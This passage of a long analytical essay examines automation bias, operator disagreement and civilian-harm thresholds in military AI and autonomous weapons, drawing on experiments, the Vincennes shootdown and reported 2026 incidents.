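The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining their familiarity with AI, experience of using it and answers to two quiz questions. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how well they understand it, and the results fit this. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. It varied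 more with familiarity alone, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, rising from 19 per cent to 29 and then falling to 22.

In the raw data, reliance was highest among people with about an average background in AI. If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory AI course could make some recruits rely on AI more, and only further training would reduce their reliance again. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

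Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong. People who trusted AI more than average were much more likely to follow an algorithm when it was described as well tested, but the description made little difference to those who trusted AI less.

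However, the main results count changed answers whether the advice was right or wrong, so a change is not necessarily evidence of automation bias. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone that inaccurate would be sensible to defer to a well-tested adviser. A smaller analysis addresses this better by looking at people with low practice scores who changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to help people judge when to follow advice, as well as how often.

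The evidence for the most knowledgeable group is limited because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical models explain at most about 2 per cent of the variation in who changed their answers. An armed force could use the results to design a course, but it would learn almost nothing about a particular operator from an AI quiz.

Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them think harder about the picture. An operator whose screen shows the software's classification from the start may be more easily influenced by it.

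### How far civilians stand in for soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. They later tested this with Laura Resnick Samotin by giving the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

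The cadets were much harder to mislead than the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

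Civilians are therefore a poor guide to how often soldiers will follow bad advice, at least if the soldiers resemble West Point cadets. The reason for the difference is less clear. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and knew more about AI. But the groups still differed in how often they followed bad advice after the researchers adjusted for both factors, so the cause may be military training, the kind of person who attends West Point, or taking a military task more seriously. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people.

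The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure appears to include trials in which people had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it, so it is not a good measure of aversion.

The cadets were not operators. They were about 22 years old, volunteered for very little course credit and had no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. For autonomous weapons, experienced sergeants would be particularly useful to study, since they are often at the controls.

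### Trust as a personal trait

Some people are more inclined than others to trust a machine they have not yet used. In a 2008 study, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. The students perceived the same machine differently, and these perceptions explained about half of the variation in their trust, beyond the effect of the machine's actual characteristics. They also found that the trust people bring to a machine differs from the trust they build by using it, and that the two relate differently to other factors.

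In a 2015 review of 127 studies, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir similarly separated a lasting disposition to trust, which varies with personality, age and culture, from trust that depends on the situation and trust that people learn from a system's performance. Training can change learned trust fairly directly, but a disposition is harder to change. An armed force may therefore have to select operators for it or give different operators different safeguards.

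Officers' trust also depends on how a force would use the system. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the technology led to the most civilian casualties. Trust did not depend on whether a rival such as China also had the technology.

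One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." An operator with this view might reject sound advice even from an excellent system, though stated trust does not reliably predict behaviour. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may be willing to approve weapons they distrust.

Lushenko also measured how consistent the officers were by showing them one scenario twice, before and after the others. Their answers matched 87 per cent of the time, so about one in eight changed during a short survey in a quiet setting. A single questionnaire before a posting would therefore be an unreliable way to assign someone to a weapon.

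Evidence on national differences is weak. Horowitz and Kahn's main analysis controls for country instead of comparing countries. Lushenko cites research in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans, but British and American operators could weigh the same factors and still stop different attacks. A country that buys a foreign weapon would therefore need to test its own operators.

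### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The study closest to real targeting suggests that operators are averse to machine recommendations. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a detailed replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

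This is important evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people, so it can't rule out that participants trusted both too much. Someone who approves 80 per cent of weak recommendations from a human and 70 per cent of equally weak ones from a machine shows aversion to the machine but still approves far too many from both. To test for automation bias, an experiment needs to include recommendations that are known to be wrong.

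Participants who were men, politically conservative or more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper. If this second-hand summary is correct, operators' thresholds for approving strikes depend partly on feelings unrelated to the quality of the software.

Reports from the war in Gaza describe more trust in machines than the experiment found. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier, and who said of the software, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Both findings could be true, since people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching, and grief or pressure to find targets could raise trust in a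 machine during a war. However, the officer's account comes from a handful of anonymous interviews, while the experiment had a large sample.

None of these experiments measures errors of omission, which may be the more serious problem when software sorts through thousands of possible targets. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft are running out of fuel when an AI highlights a single building. Even a commander who distrusts the recommendation might examine that building carefully and never see the alternatives that the software ranked lower.

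### The Minab school strike

Two incidents in the 2026 war with Iran have drawn attention to trust in military AI, but the public evidence about both is incomplete. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, most of them children. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting.

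Outdated data probably caused the strike on the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is unclear whether Maven recommended the school as a target or what anyone did to check the target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

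An article in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure is the average interval between strikes, not a measured review time. Many teams can work at once, and planners may have approved some targets before the war began.

The strike would be a case of automation bias if an operator had evidence that the building was a school and deferred to the software anyway. But if the operator carefully checked the recommendation against the same outdated records, they were not especially trusting, and more scepticism would have helped only with access to a newer source. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir has since changed the software to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could catch old data however trusting the operator is, if newer data exist.

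### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported the other incident on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot in the spring about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

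Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, did not respond to CNN. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond either.

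Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias, and if the sources are right, the analyst did trust the chatbot too much. But Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

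In the Israeli experiment, people were more cautious about advice from software, but they knew where it came from. The familiar format of the analyst's report apparently hid AI's role from the officers who received it, so even an officer who strongly distrusted AI had no particular reason to be careful. Intelligence reports that use AI should therefore identify which conclusions came from it and link them to the original evidence. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that, according to experts CNN quoted, the US government has no single standard for verifying information that AI tools generate.

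Although neither incident involved an operator watching an autonomous weapon, both are relevant to such weapons because an operator who sets a drone's search area or target list relies on intelligence prepared by others. A false entry in that intelligence would become part of the weapon's instructions before the operator had anything to supervise.

### Explanations

Explanations seem to help people who distrust a system too much. In the Israeli experiment, when participants received more detail about the source data, they approved AI recommendations as often as human ones. That is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. The same explanation could lead an operator who already trusts the system too much to approve a bad target.

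A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the designs that best counter automation bias make people think critically and check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. For example, the explanation "Military vehicle, based on shape and movement" sounds convincing but gives the operator nothing to check. A display showing that the latest image of a building is eight years old lets even a novice see a reason to hold fire.

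### Confidence displays

Displaying a figure for the software's certainty can help operators who adjust their trust to it, as the West Point cadets seemed to do with information about testing. It helps operators less if they ignore such information, and it misleads the most responsive ones if the figure is too high. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that analysts and commanders must understand how a model produced its certainty figure and should normally corroborate the target with other intelligence.

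Showing a confidence score also doesn't settle how high the score must be for a reviewer to approve a target. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British officer with connections to the Israeli military says that its reviewers might require 95 per cent certainty for a low-value target but accept 60 per cent for an important one. This is one person's account. If the software's figures were accurate, two in five targets approved at exactly 60 per cent would be wrong.

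An armed force can reduce differences between operators by setting one minimum confidence level for each type of target, but operators will then all repeat any mistake in that level. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting that attributes the use of Lavender to confidence levels commanders had accepted, and they think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect. If they are right, the remedy is to change the commanders' rules, since retraining individual reviewers would have little effect.

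### Forced delay

Making people wait or commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice can reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this with 199 people making decisions about food with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. On average, these participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought.

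A delay before approval may therefore help least with operators who dislike checking, because they can spend the ten seconds waiting for the approve button to light up. Asking operators for their own assessment before showing them the recommendation is probably better, because it records what they saw independently of the software. Operators under pressure may still try to get around any design they find annoying.

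The delay has to come before approval and never before the stop control, and a missile-defence battery can rarely afford one at all.

### Training with planted errors

People make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite. Trainers can counter this by planting wrong recommendations in exercises. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* reports that the Israeli military uses simulations to teach commanders to recognise when a system behaves abnormally, and has procedures that encourage critical use.

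Some experimental evidence supports exposing operators to an automated aid's failures during training. In a 2008 study, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The study was small and did not involve weapons, and a person can check more information and still miss the error.

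Training with planted errors can also backfire. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a normally reliable system less after it failed. An operator who already doubts the machine may conclude from a week of planted errors that it is useless, and then reject a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian. Exercises should include cases in which the software is right and the operator's first impression is wrong. Trainers should also tell operators how often the real system fails, since exercises contain far more errors than normal service.

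The same article in War on the Rocks proposes a second AI that challenges each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help an operator who would otherwise never look for objections. But a trusting operator may take the absence of an objection as proof that the target is valid, when the second AI may have missed an error because it uses the same outdated map as the first.

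Before choosing among these remedies, an armed force could measure each operator's threshold for accepting recommendations by presenting a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. An operator who approves 40 per cent of the invalid targets probably needs planted errors and a rule that operators record their own judgement before seeing the software's advice. Better evidence of the software's reliability would be more useful to an operator who rejects 40 per cent of the valid targets, and another warning about automation bias could lead that operator to reject even more of them.

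## Judgements about who may be attacked and at what cost

Rested, well-trained operators who are sensibly sceptical of their software can still disagree about whether to attack. They may disagree about what the target is or how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify. The best-known disagreement about what a target was occurred on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had just judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

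### The Vincennes and the Sides

The main official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the admiral who led the inquiry. The Airbus took off late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian patrol boats. The ship's missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after its radar first detected the plane.

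The crew made two serious mistakes. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator selected its track but left the device for reading transponder codes pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground that was sending the same code as Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14, although the airliner was sending only a civilian code.

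Then, in the half-minute before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending. The ship's data show that it climbed the whole time. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the altitude on the screen in front of him.

The Fogarty report attributes the false altitude to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who already expected an attack unconsciously made the evidence fit. Cox (2018), in the Navy history *H-020-1*, instead explains that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, after the computers had given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. The Fogarty report found that no two aircraft shared a number, but this doesn't rule out Cox's explanation, because a number could pass from one aircraft to another.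 The report's timeline shows a Vincennes operator briefly selecting track 4474 when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, but it was flying at about 380. If Cox is right, a display that never reused numbers would have helped more than training in coping with stress.

The ship's Aegis system displayed the right altitude and civilian code, but the crew had to identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in endorsing the report that Aegis could not do this. Some later accounts, including the one by Kahn and colleagues, nevertheless say that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

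The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* draws on interviews with David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*. A data link gave Carlson's ship "virtually the same information" that Rogers had on the large displays. This is true of the radar tracks, but the captains' situations differed in other ways.

| | Vincennes | Sides |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude in the ship's data | Climbing | Climbing |
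| Transponder | Civilian code, plus one military code wrongly matched to the aircraft | Civilian code |
| Radar signals from the aircraft | None detected | None detected |
| Answers to radio warnings | None | None |
| Path of the aircraft | Straight towards the ship | Past the ship |
| What the captain believed | An F-14, which crew members later said was descending | An F-14, climbing |
| Other demands | Gun battle, a jammed gun and violent turns | No fighting |

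Carlson also mistook the aircraft for an F-14, because the label on his screen came from the Vincennes. He judged the supposed fighter harmless because it was slow and climbing, gave off no radar signals and was well within range of his missiles. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, but Carlson's own account contradicts this.

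Two operators on Carlson's ship, the Sides, recalled identifying the track as a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims and reporting this to the officer who advised him, but the officer did not remember hearing it. The correct identification was therefore available on the Sides before the launch, but neither captain received it.

Rogers had heard reports of a descent before his final judgement and Carlson had not, so their views about three minutes earlier are a fairer comparison. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the Vincennes announced that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned. Both captains believed it was an F-14, and according to the Fogarty report, the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct. Carlson was astonished by the announcement.

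A simple formula shows how two people can agree about the evidence and still choose differently. Let *p* be the probability that an aircraft is attacking, *W* the harm of shooting down an innocent one, and *M* the harm of letting an attacker through. Firing does less expected harm than waiting if

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

A captain who considers both mistakes equally bad should fire if an attack is more than 50 per cent likely. One who considers the wrongful shot four times worse should wait until it is more than 80 per cent likely. If both put the probability at 60 per cent, only the first should fire. In the Gulf, the captains also faced different risks, since an attack on the Vincennes would have killed Rogers's crew and not Carlson's. They probably disagreed about how likely an attack was as well. Rogers thought that the F-14 might carry anti-ship weapons, while Carlson gave more weight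 to the lack of precedent.

There is some evidence that Rogers was generally quicker to use force. A month earlier, Carlson's predecessor on the Sides had protested when Rogers ordered the frigate to move into position behind an Iranian warship, and headquarters told the Vincennes to back off. Carlson recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* that the cruiser was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser". But Carlson was a public critic of Rogers, and Rogers did let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because it was sending no radar signals.

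The Fogarty report concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Carlson thought there had been enough information to prevent the shootdown and blamed himself for not asking the Vincennes to recheck the transponder code. He had assumed that the more advanced ship knew something he didn't.

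Even senior officers who reviewed the case without time pressure disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive.

### What the law requires

The law of war's principle of distinction requires operators to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must assume that they are. The protocol sets no threshold for doubt, so one operator may hold fire at a 10 per cent chance that someone is a civilian and another only at 30 per cent.

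Proportionality applies even when the target is clearly military. Provost and Wijenayake write in *Collateral kids* that an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. According to the *Joint Symposium*, a series of posts on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the harm must be incidental to an attack on a military objective, and the attacker must weigh it for that specific attack. An operator therefore has to estimate how many civilians the strike will harm and how much military advantage it will bring, and then decide whether the harm is excessive. Better sensors can improve the estimate of civilian harm, but they can't determine how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a radar.

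Lawyers usually judge the result by what a reasonable military commander would have decided. A committee that had reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague proposed this standard in 2000. It accepted that commanders with different doctrines and combat experience would not always agree in close cases. In its 2003 judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) points out that investigators may use only information that was available when the attacker decided.

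The standard therefore allows a range of answers. Suppose reasonable commanders would accept between zero and four civilian deaths to destroy a particular rocket launcher. An operator who refuses to risk one death and another who accepts three are both within the law. Someone who would accept 50 is not, however sincere they are. The law rules out some settings for a weapon but usually leaves more than one that is lawful.

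### How far experts agree

The range might not matter much if experienced people gave similar answers. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

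The researchers looked for three signs of reliable judgement: that experts give similar answers, respond to relevant facts and resist irrelevant influences. The experts and officers responded to relevant facts, so they were not answering at random, but they did not come close to agreeing on the number of civilians an attack could kill. Among both academics and officers, Americans and non-Americans also differed greatly in how much they agreed within their own group.

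The method is well suited to studying differences in values because everyone read the same description, whereas two operators looking at a real radar screen may disagree because one has noticed something the other missed. The participants could still have imagined different situations, since a short scenario leaves out a lot about how much an attack would help. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's explanation is that nobody can say how many deaths should be permitted for a given military value. The researchers had hoped that experts could supply that number.

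In hypothetical cases, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Statman, who helped write the Israeli military's code of ethics, described this as a difference between Israeli officers and their "international counterparts", but the other officers were all American. The finding doesn't show which military kills fewer civilians in war. But it suggests that an American weapon with American default settings might not behave as an Israeli crew would choose, and that an Israeli weapon with Israeli settings might not behave as an American crew would choose.

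An earlier study, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon's *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, suggests that policy preferences are one source of the differences. In it, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged whether targeted killings of suspected terrorists were proportionate. Their judgements changed with legally relevant facts but, despite their legal training, were also closely linked to their policy preferences. The effect of the facts was tested in an experiment, while the link with preferences is only a correlation. A lawyer might oppose targeted killing because the attacks seem disproportionate, rather than find them disproportionate because they already oppose it.

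*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the 2020 experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It proposes understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. On this view, a good commander takes civilian lives seriously and attacks with real reluctance, and there may be no correct number to find. This could help a military academy train commanders, but programmers can't specify reluctance as a setting in an autonomous weapon.

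Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that because experts can't agree on how many civilian deaths are acceptable, the law should concentrate on how the military checks an attack beforehand and investigates harm afterwards. An inspector can verify whether an operator looked for civilians and used a recent image, even if the inspector would have set a different limit on deaths. But two crews could follow the same careful procedure and still accept very different numbers of deaths, so the procedure alone doesn't make a weapon predictable.

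### Error, scatter and disagreement

When operators disagree, an armed force needs to know why, because different causes need different remedies. The report that the airliner was descending was plainly wrong, since the ship's data showed it climbing. Better equipment and checks can prevent this kind of mistake. The large displays on the Vincennes couldn't show altitude as it changed, so the crew had to check a smaller screen for it. Crowe recommended studying a way to mark aircraft as climbing or descending on the large displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially those that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain had to fire.

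Other differences are unwanted scatter, where a person's answer depends on things they would agree are irrelevant. An officer might accept three deaths before lunch and one after it, or be stricter because the previous case involved a school. Lack of sleep can also cause scatter, because it changes how people reason about moral dilemmas. Nobody defends scatter as a matter of conscience, so the armed force can reduce it with checklists, worked examples and independent second opinions.

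Legitimate disagreement remains even when people have the facts right and answer consistently. Bohrer and Osiel's *Proportionality in Military Force* describes a disagreement over how to weigh the lives of a country's own soldiers against those of civilians. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put the safety of soldiers first, Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians whatever their nationality, and David Luban counts soldiers and civilians equally. Suppose a commander can destroy a launcher with a drone, which would probably kill two civilians, or with a raid, which would probably kill one soldier. Kasher and Yadlin's principle favours the drone, and the others favour the raid. If the raid would kill three soldiers, Luban's principle favours the drone too.

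Provost and Wijenayake argue that harm to a child must weigh more than harm to an adult. Software that counts each person near a target as one conflicts with their view, even though it may look neutral. If the software instead counted each child as two, a limit of three would allow a strike expected to kill one adult and one child, but not one expected to kill two children.

An armed force could measure scatter fairly cheaply by giving officers the same case twice, as Lushenko did, but some weeks apart and mixed in with many other cases. It might ask each officer for the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept. The variance caused by inconsistency is half the average squared difference between an officer's two answers. In an invented example where all the answers have a variance of 25 and the average squared difference is 18, inconsistency accounts for 9, or 36 per cent, and lasting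 differences between officers account for the other 16.

Averaging the independent answers of three officers would cut the variance due to inconsistency from 9 to 3. It would also mix their principles without settling which one the force should follow. Someone with the authority to choose that principle has to do so, and should give reasons that others can challenge.

Consistency doesn't prove that a judgement is legitimate. An officer who misunderstands how far a bomb throws fragments will make the same mistake every time, and so will one who cares less about civilians of a particular religion. The force therefore needs to ask officers for their reasons as well as their numbers. It can correct the first officer's misunderstanding with a diagram of the blast, but it should not give the second any role in using weapons.

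### Settings chosen by each crew

People must turn these judgements into settings before an autonomous weapon finds a target, because the weapon can't follow a general instruction to be proportionate. For example, someone might choose how certain the software must be that an object is a military truck, or how many people it may detect nearby before it must hold fire. If each crew chooses its own thresholds, identical weapons will behave differently.

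Suppose drones of one type find 100 military trucks in a month. Their estimate of civilian deaths is zero in 60 cases, one or two in 25, three to five in ten, and more than five in the other five. The estimates average 1.5 deaths in the group of 25 and four in the group of ten.

| Crew's limit on expected deaths | Trucks attacked | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 |
| Two | 85 | about 38 |
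| Five | 95 | about 78 |

Raising the limit from two to five adds only ten attacks but doubles the expected deaths. A commander who compared these crews by how many trucks they destroyed would hardly notice the difference. Civilians in the area would be much safer under one crew than another, but they could not know why or do anything about it.

There are still good reasons to let crews choose the limit. They may know that a market opens at six, that the local militia uses ambulances, or that the trucks are about to shell a town. The military value of a truck can change within an hour, and the law requires attackers to weigh the harm from a specific attack against the advantage they expect from it. An office that sets the limit months earlier can't take account of this. An operator who has to choose a limit may also think harder about the people near the target than one who finds it already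 filled in.

But crews often choose their settings in bad conditions. They may be tired, angry about a friend's death or under orders to destroy more trucks, and they can easily change a setting without anyone noticing. A commander who gives the same order to three crews can't predict what their weapons will do without knowing all three settings. Testers can't guarantee the weapon's error rate either, because it depends on choices that crews will make after the test.

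### Settings fixed for the whole force

Designers or senior commanders can instead fix the thresholds. They have time to consult lawyers, study past strikes and compare the effects of several limits. Every crew then applies the same rule, and testers can check the weapon at the settings it will use. The force can also publish the rule, or at least show it to a parliamentary committee, which would be impossible if hundreds of crews each chose their own.

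But fixing a threshold applies one official's judgement, including any mistakes, to every crew. If the official in the truck example chooses a limit of five, no crew can be stricter, and each crew that finds 100 trucks can be expected to cause about 78 deaths. Experts can't agree on a number, so there is little reason to trust the one the official prefers.

The crew of the Vincennes was partly following a fixed rule of this kind. The task force's headquarters had directed ships to label all aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the airliner this label as it flew out over the sea. According to Crowe's endorsement of the Fogarty report, the aircraft would have kept a hostile label even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, and the crew would probably have done nothing differently. Under the rule, every American ship had to presume that any airliner leaving Iran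 was hostile until it was shown not to be. Crist ordered a correction after the shootdown.

The Vincennes also had a much narrower automatic rule, which labelled unknown aircraft as enemies if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 knots or more, among other conditions. The Airbus was at 13,500 feet and about 380 knots when the missiles hit it. These limits made the rule fairly safe for airliners, because hardly any could fly that high and that fast. But the rule would also have missed a slow, low-flying attacker, so the crew still had to judge most aircraft for themselves.

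An enemy can also learn a fixed threshold. If a drone never attacks when it detects three people nearby, an enemy driver can carry three prisoners and travel safely. Different settings for each crew would make this harder to exploit, but civilians' safety would then depend on which crew they encountered, which is a serious harm to accept for the sake of unpredictability. A limit of two deaths would restrain careless crews, but careful crews may come to see it as permission and stop looking for ways to avoid those deaths.

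### Settings within limits

A compromise is to set limits and let crews choose within them. In the truck example, headquarters could forbid any attack with more than two expected deaths and set the default at zero. Depending on the limit each chose, crews could then attack between 60 and 85 trucks, with up to about 38 expected deaths in total. The most permissive crew would cause half as many deaths as it would with a limit of five.

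The rules for changing a setting can depend on whether the change makes it stricter or looser. For a drone that hunts trucks, any operator should be able to make the setting stricter at once, because the usual downside is a missed truck. Making it looser, even within the outer limits, could require a written reason and the agreement of a second person who has not seen the first person's choice. The looser setting should expire at the end of the mission, so that the next crew doesn't inherit it without knowing. Missile defence needs limits on how strict the setting can be as well as how loose, because a crew that demands near-certainty before firing may let a missile hit a hospital.

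Some attacks will be important enough to justify an exception, and the armed force can refer those to a higher commander. The US did this with crewed aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. According to press reports that year, they made more than 50 requests and he approved them all. The rule may have discouraged commanders from proposing worse strikes, but a reviewer who never refuses adds little protection. Headquarters should therefore track how often its reviewers refuse requests, and occasionally have two of them judge the same request independently.

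To choose the limits, which is the hardest part, an armed force could start by asking its own officers and lawyers, and some outside experts, to judge realistic cases with different targets and numbers of civilians. It could forbid settings that hardly anyone defends, but it should not just adopt the average of the rest, because if most of its officers are too willing to accept civilian deaths, the average will be too high. The limits also have to vary with the target, since two expected civilian deaths may be excessive for an empty truck but not for a launcher about to fire on a city. If the software can't reliably tell the truck from the launcher, the weapon should use the stricter limit for both or wait for a person to decide.

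## Whether human variation is a reason for more autonomy

Two crews with identical weapons may accept different numbers of civilian deaths, and either crew's judgment may be worse after a night without sleep. An armed force could respond by leaving more decisions to software, which doesn't get tired or want revenge, and every copy of which applies the same limits. Some scholars think autonomous weapons could therefore follow the law of war more reliably than soldiers.

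### Arkin's argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin expects robots to behave better in war than soldiers in the same situation, though not perfectly. One reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait until the danger is clear, because if the car holds a bomb, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

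Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before they fire. They need not feel fear or anger, and they could avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency to interpret new information to fit what one already believes, which may have affected the crew of the Vincennes. A robot working alongside soldiers might record their misconduct, and its presence alone could discourage some of it.

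Several of these advantages don't require autonomy. The operator of a remote-controlled robot can wait at the checkpoint without risking a soldier's life, and better sensors help a person as well as a program. Software can also make mistakes that resemble scenario fulfilment, as when Patriot mistook a Tornado aircraft for an incoming missile because its missile profile was broad. The argument for removing the operator therefore depends mainly on speed and the absence of emotion, so it matters how much harm soldiers' emotions cause.

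### The 2006 survey of US troops

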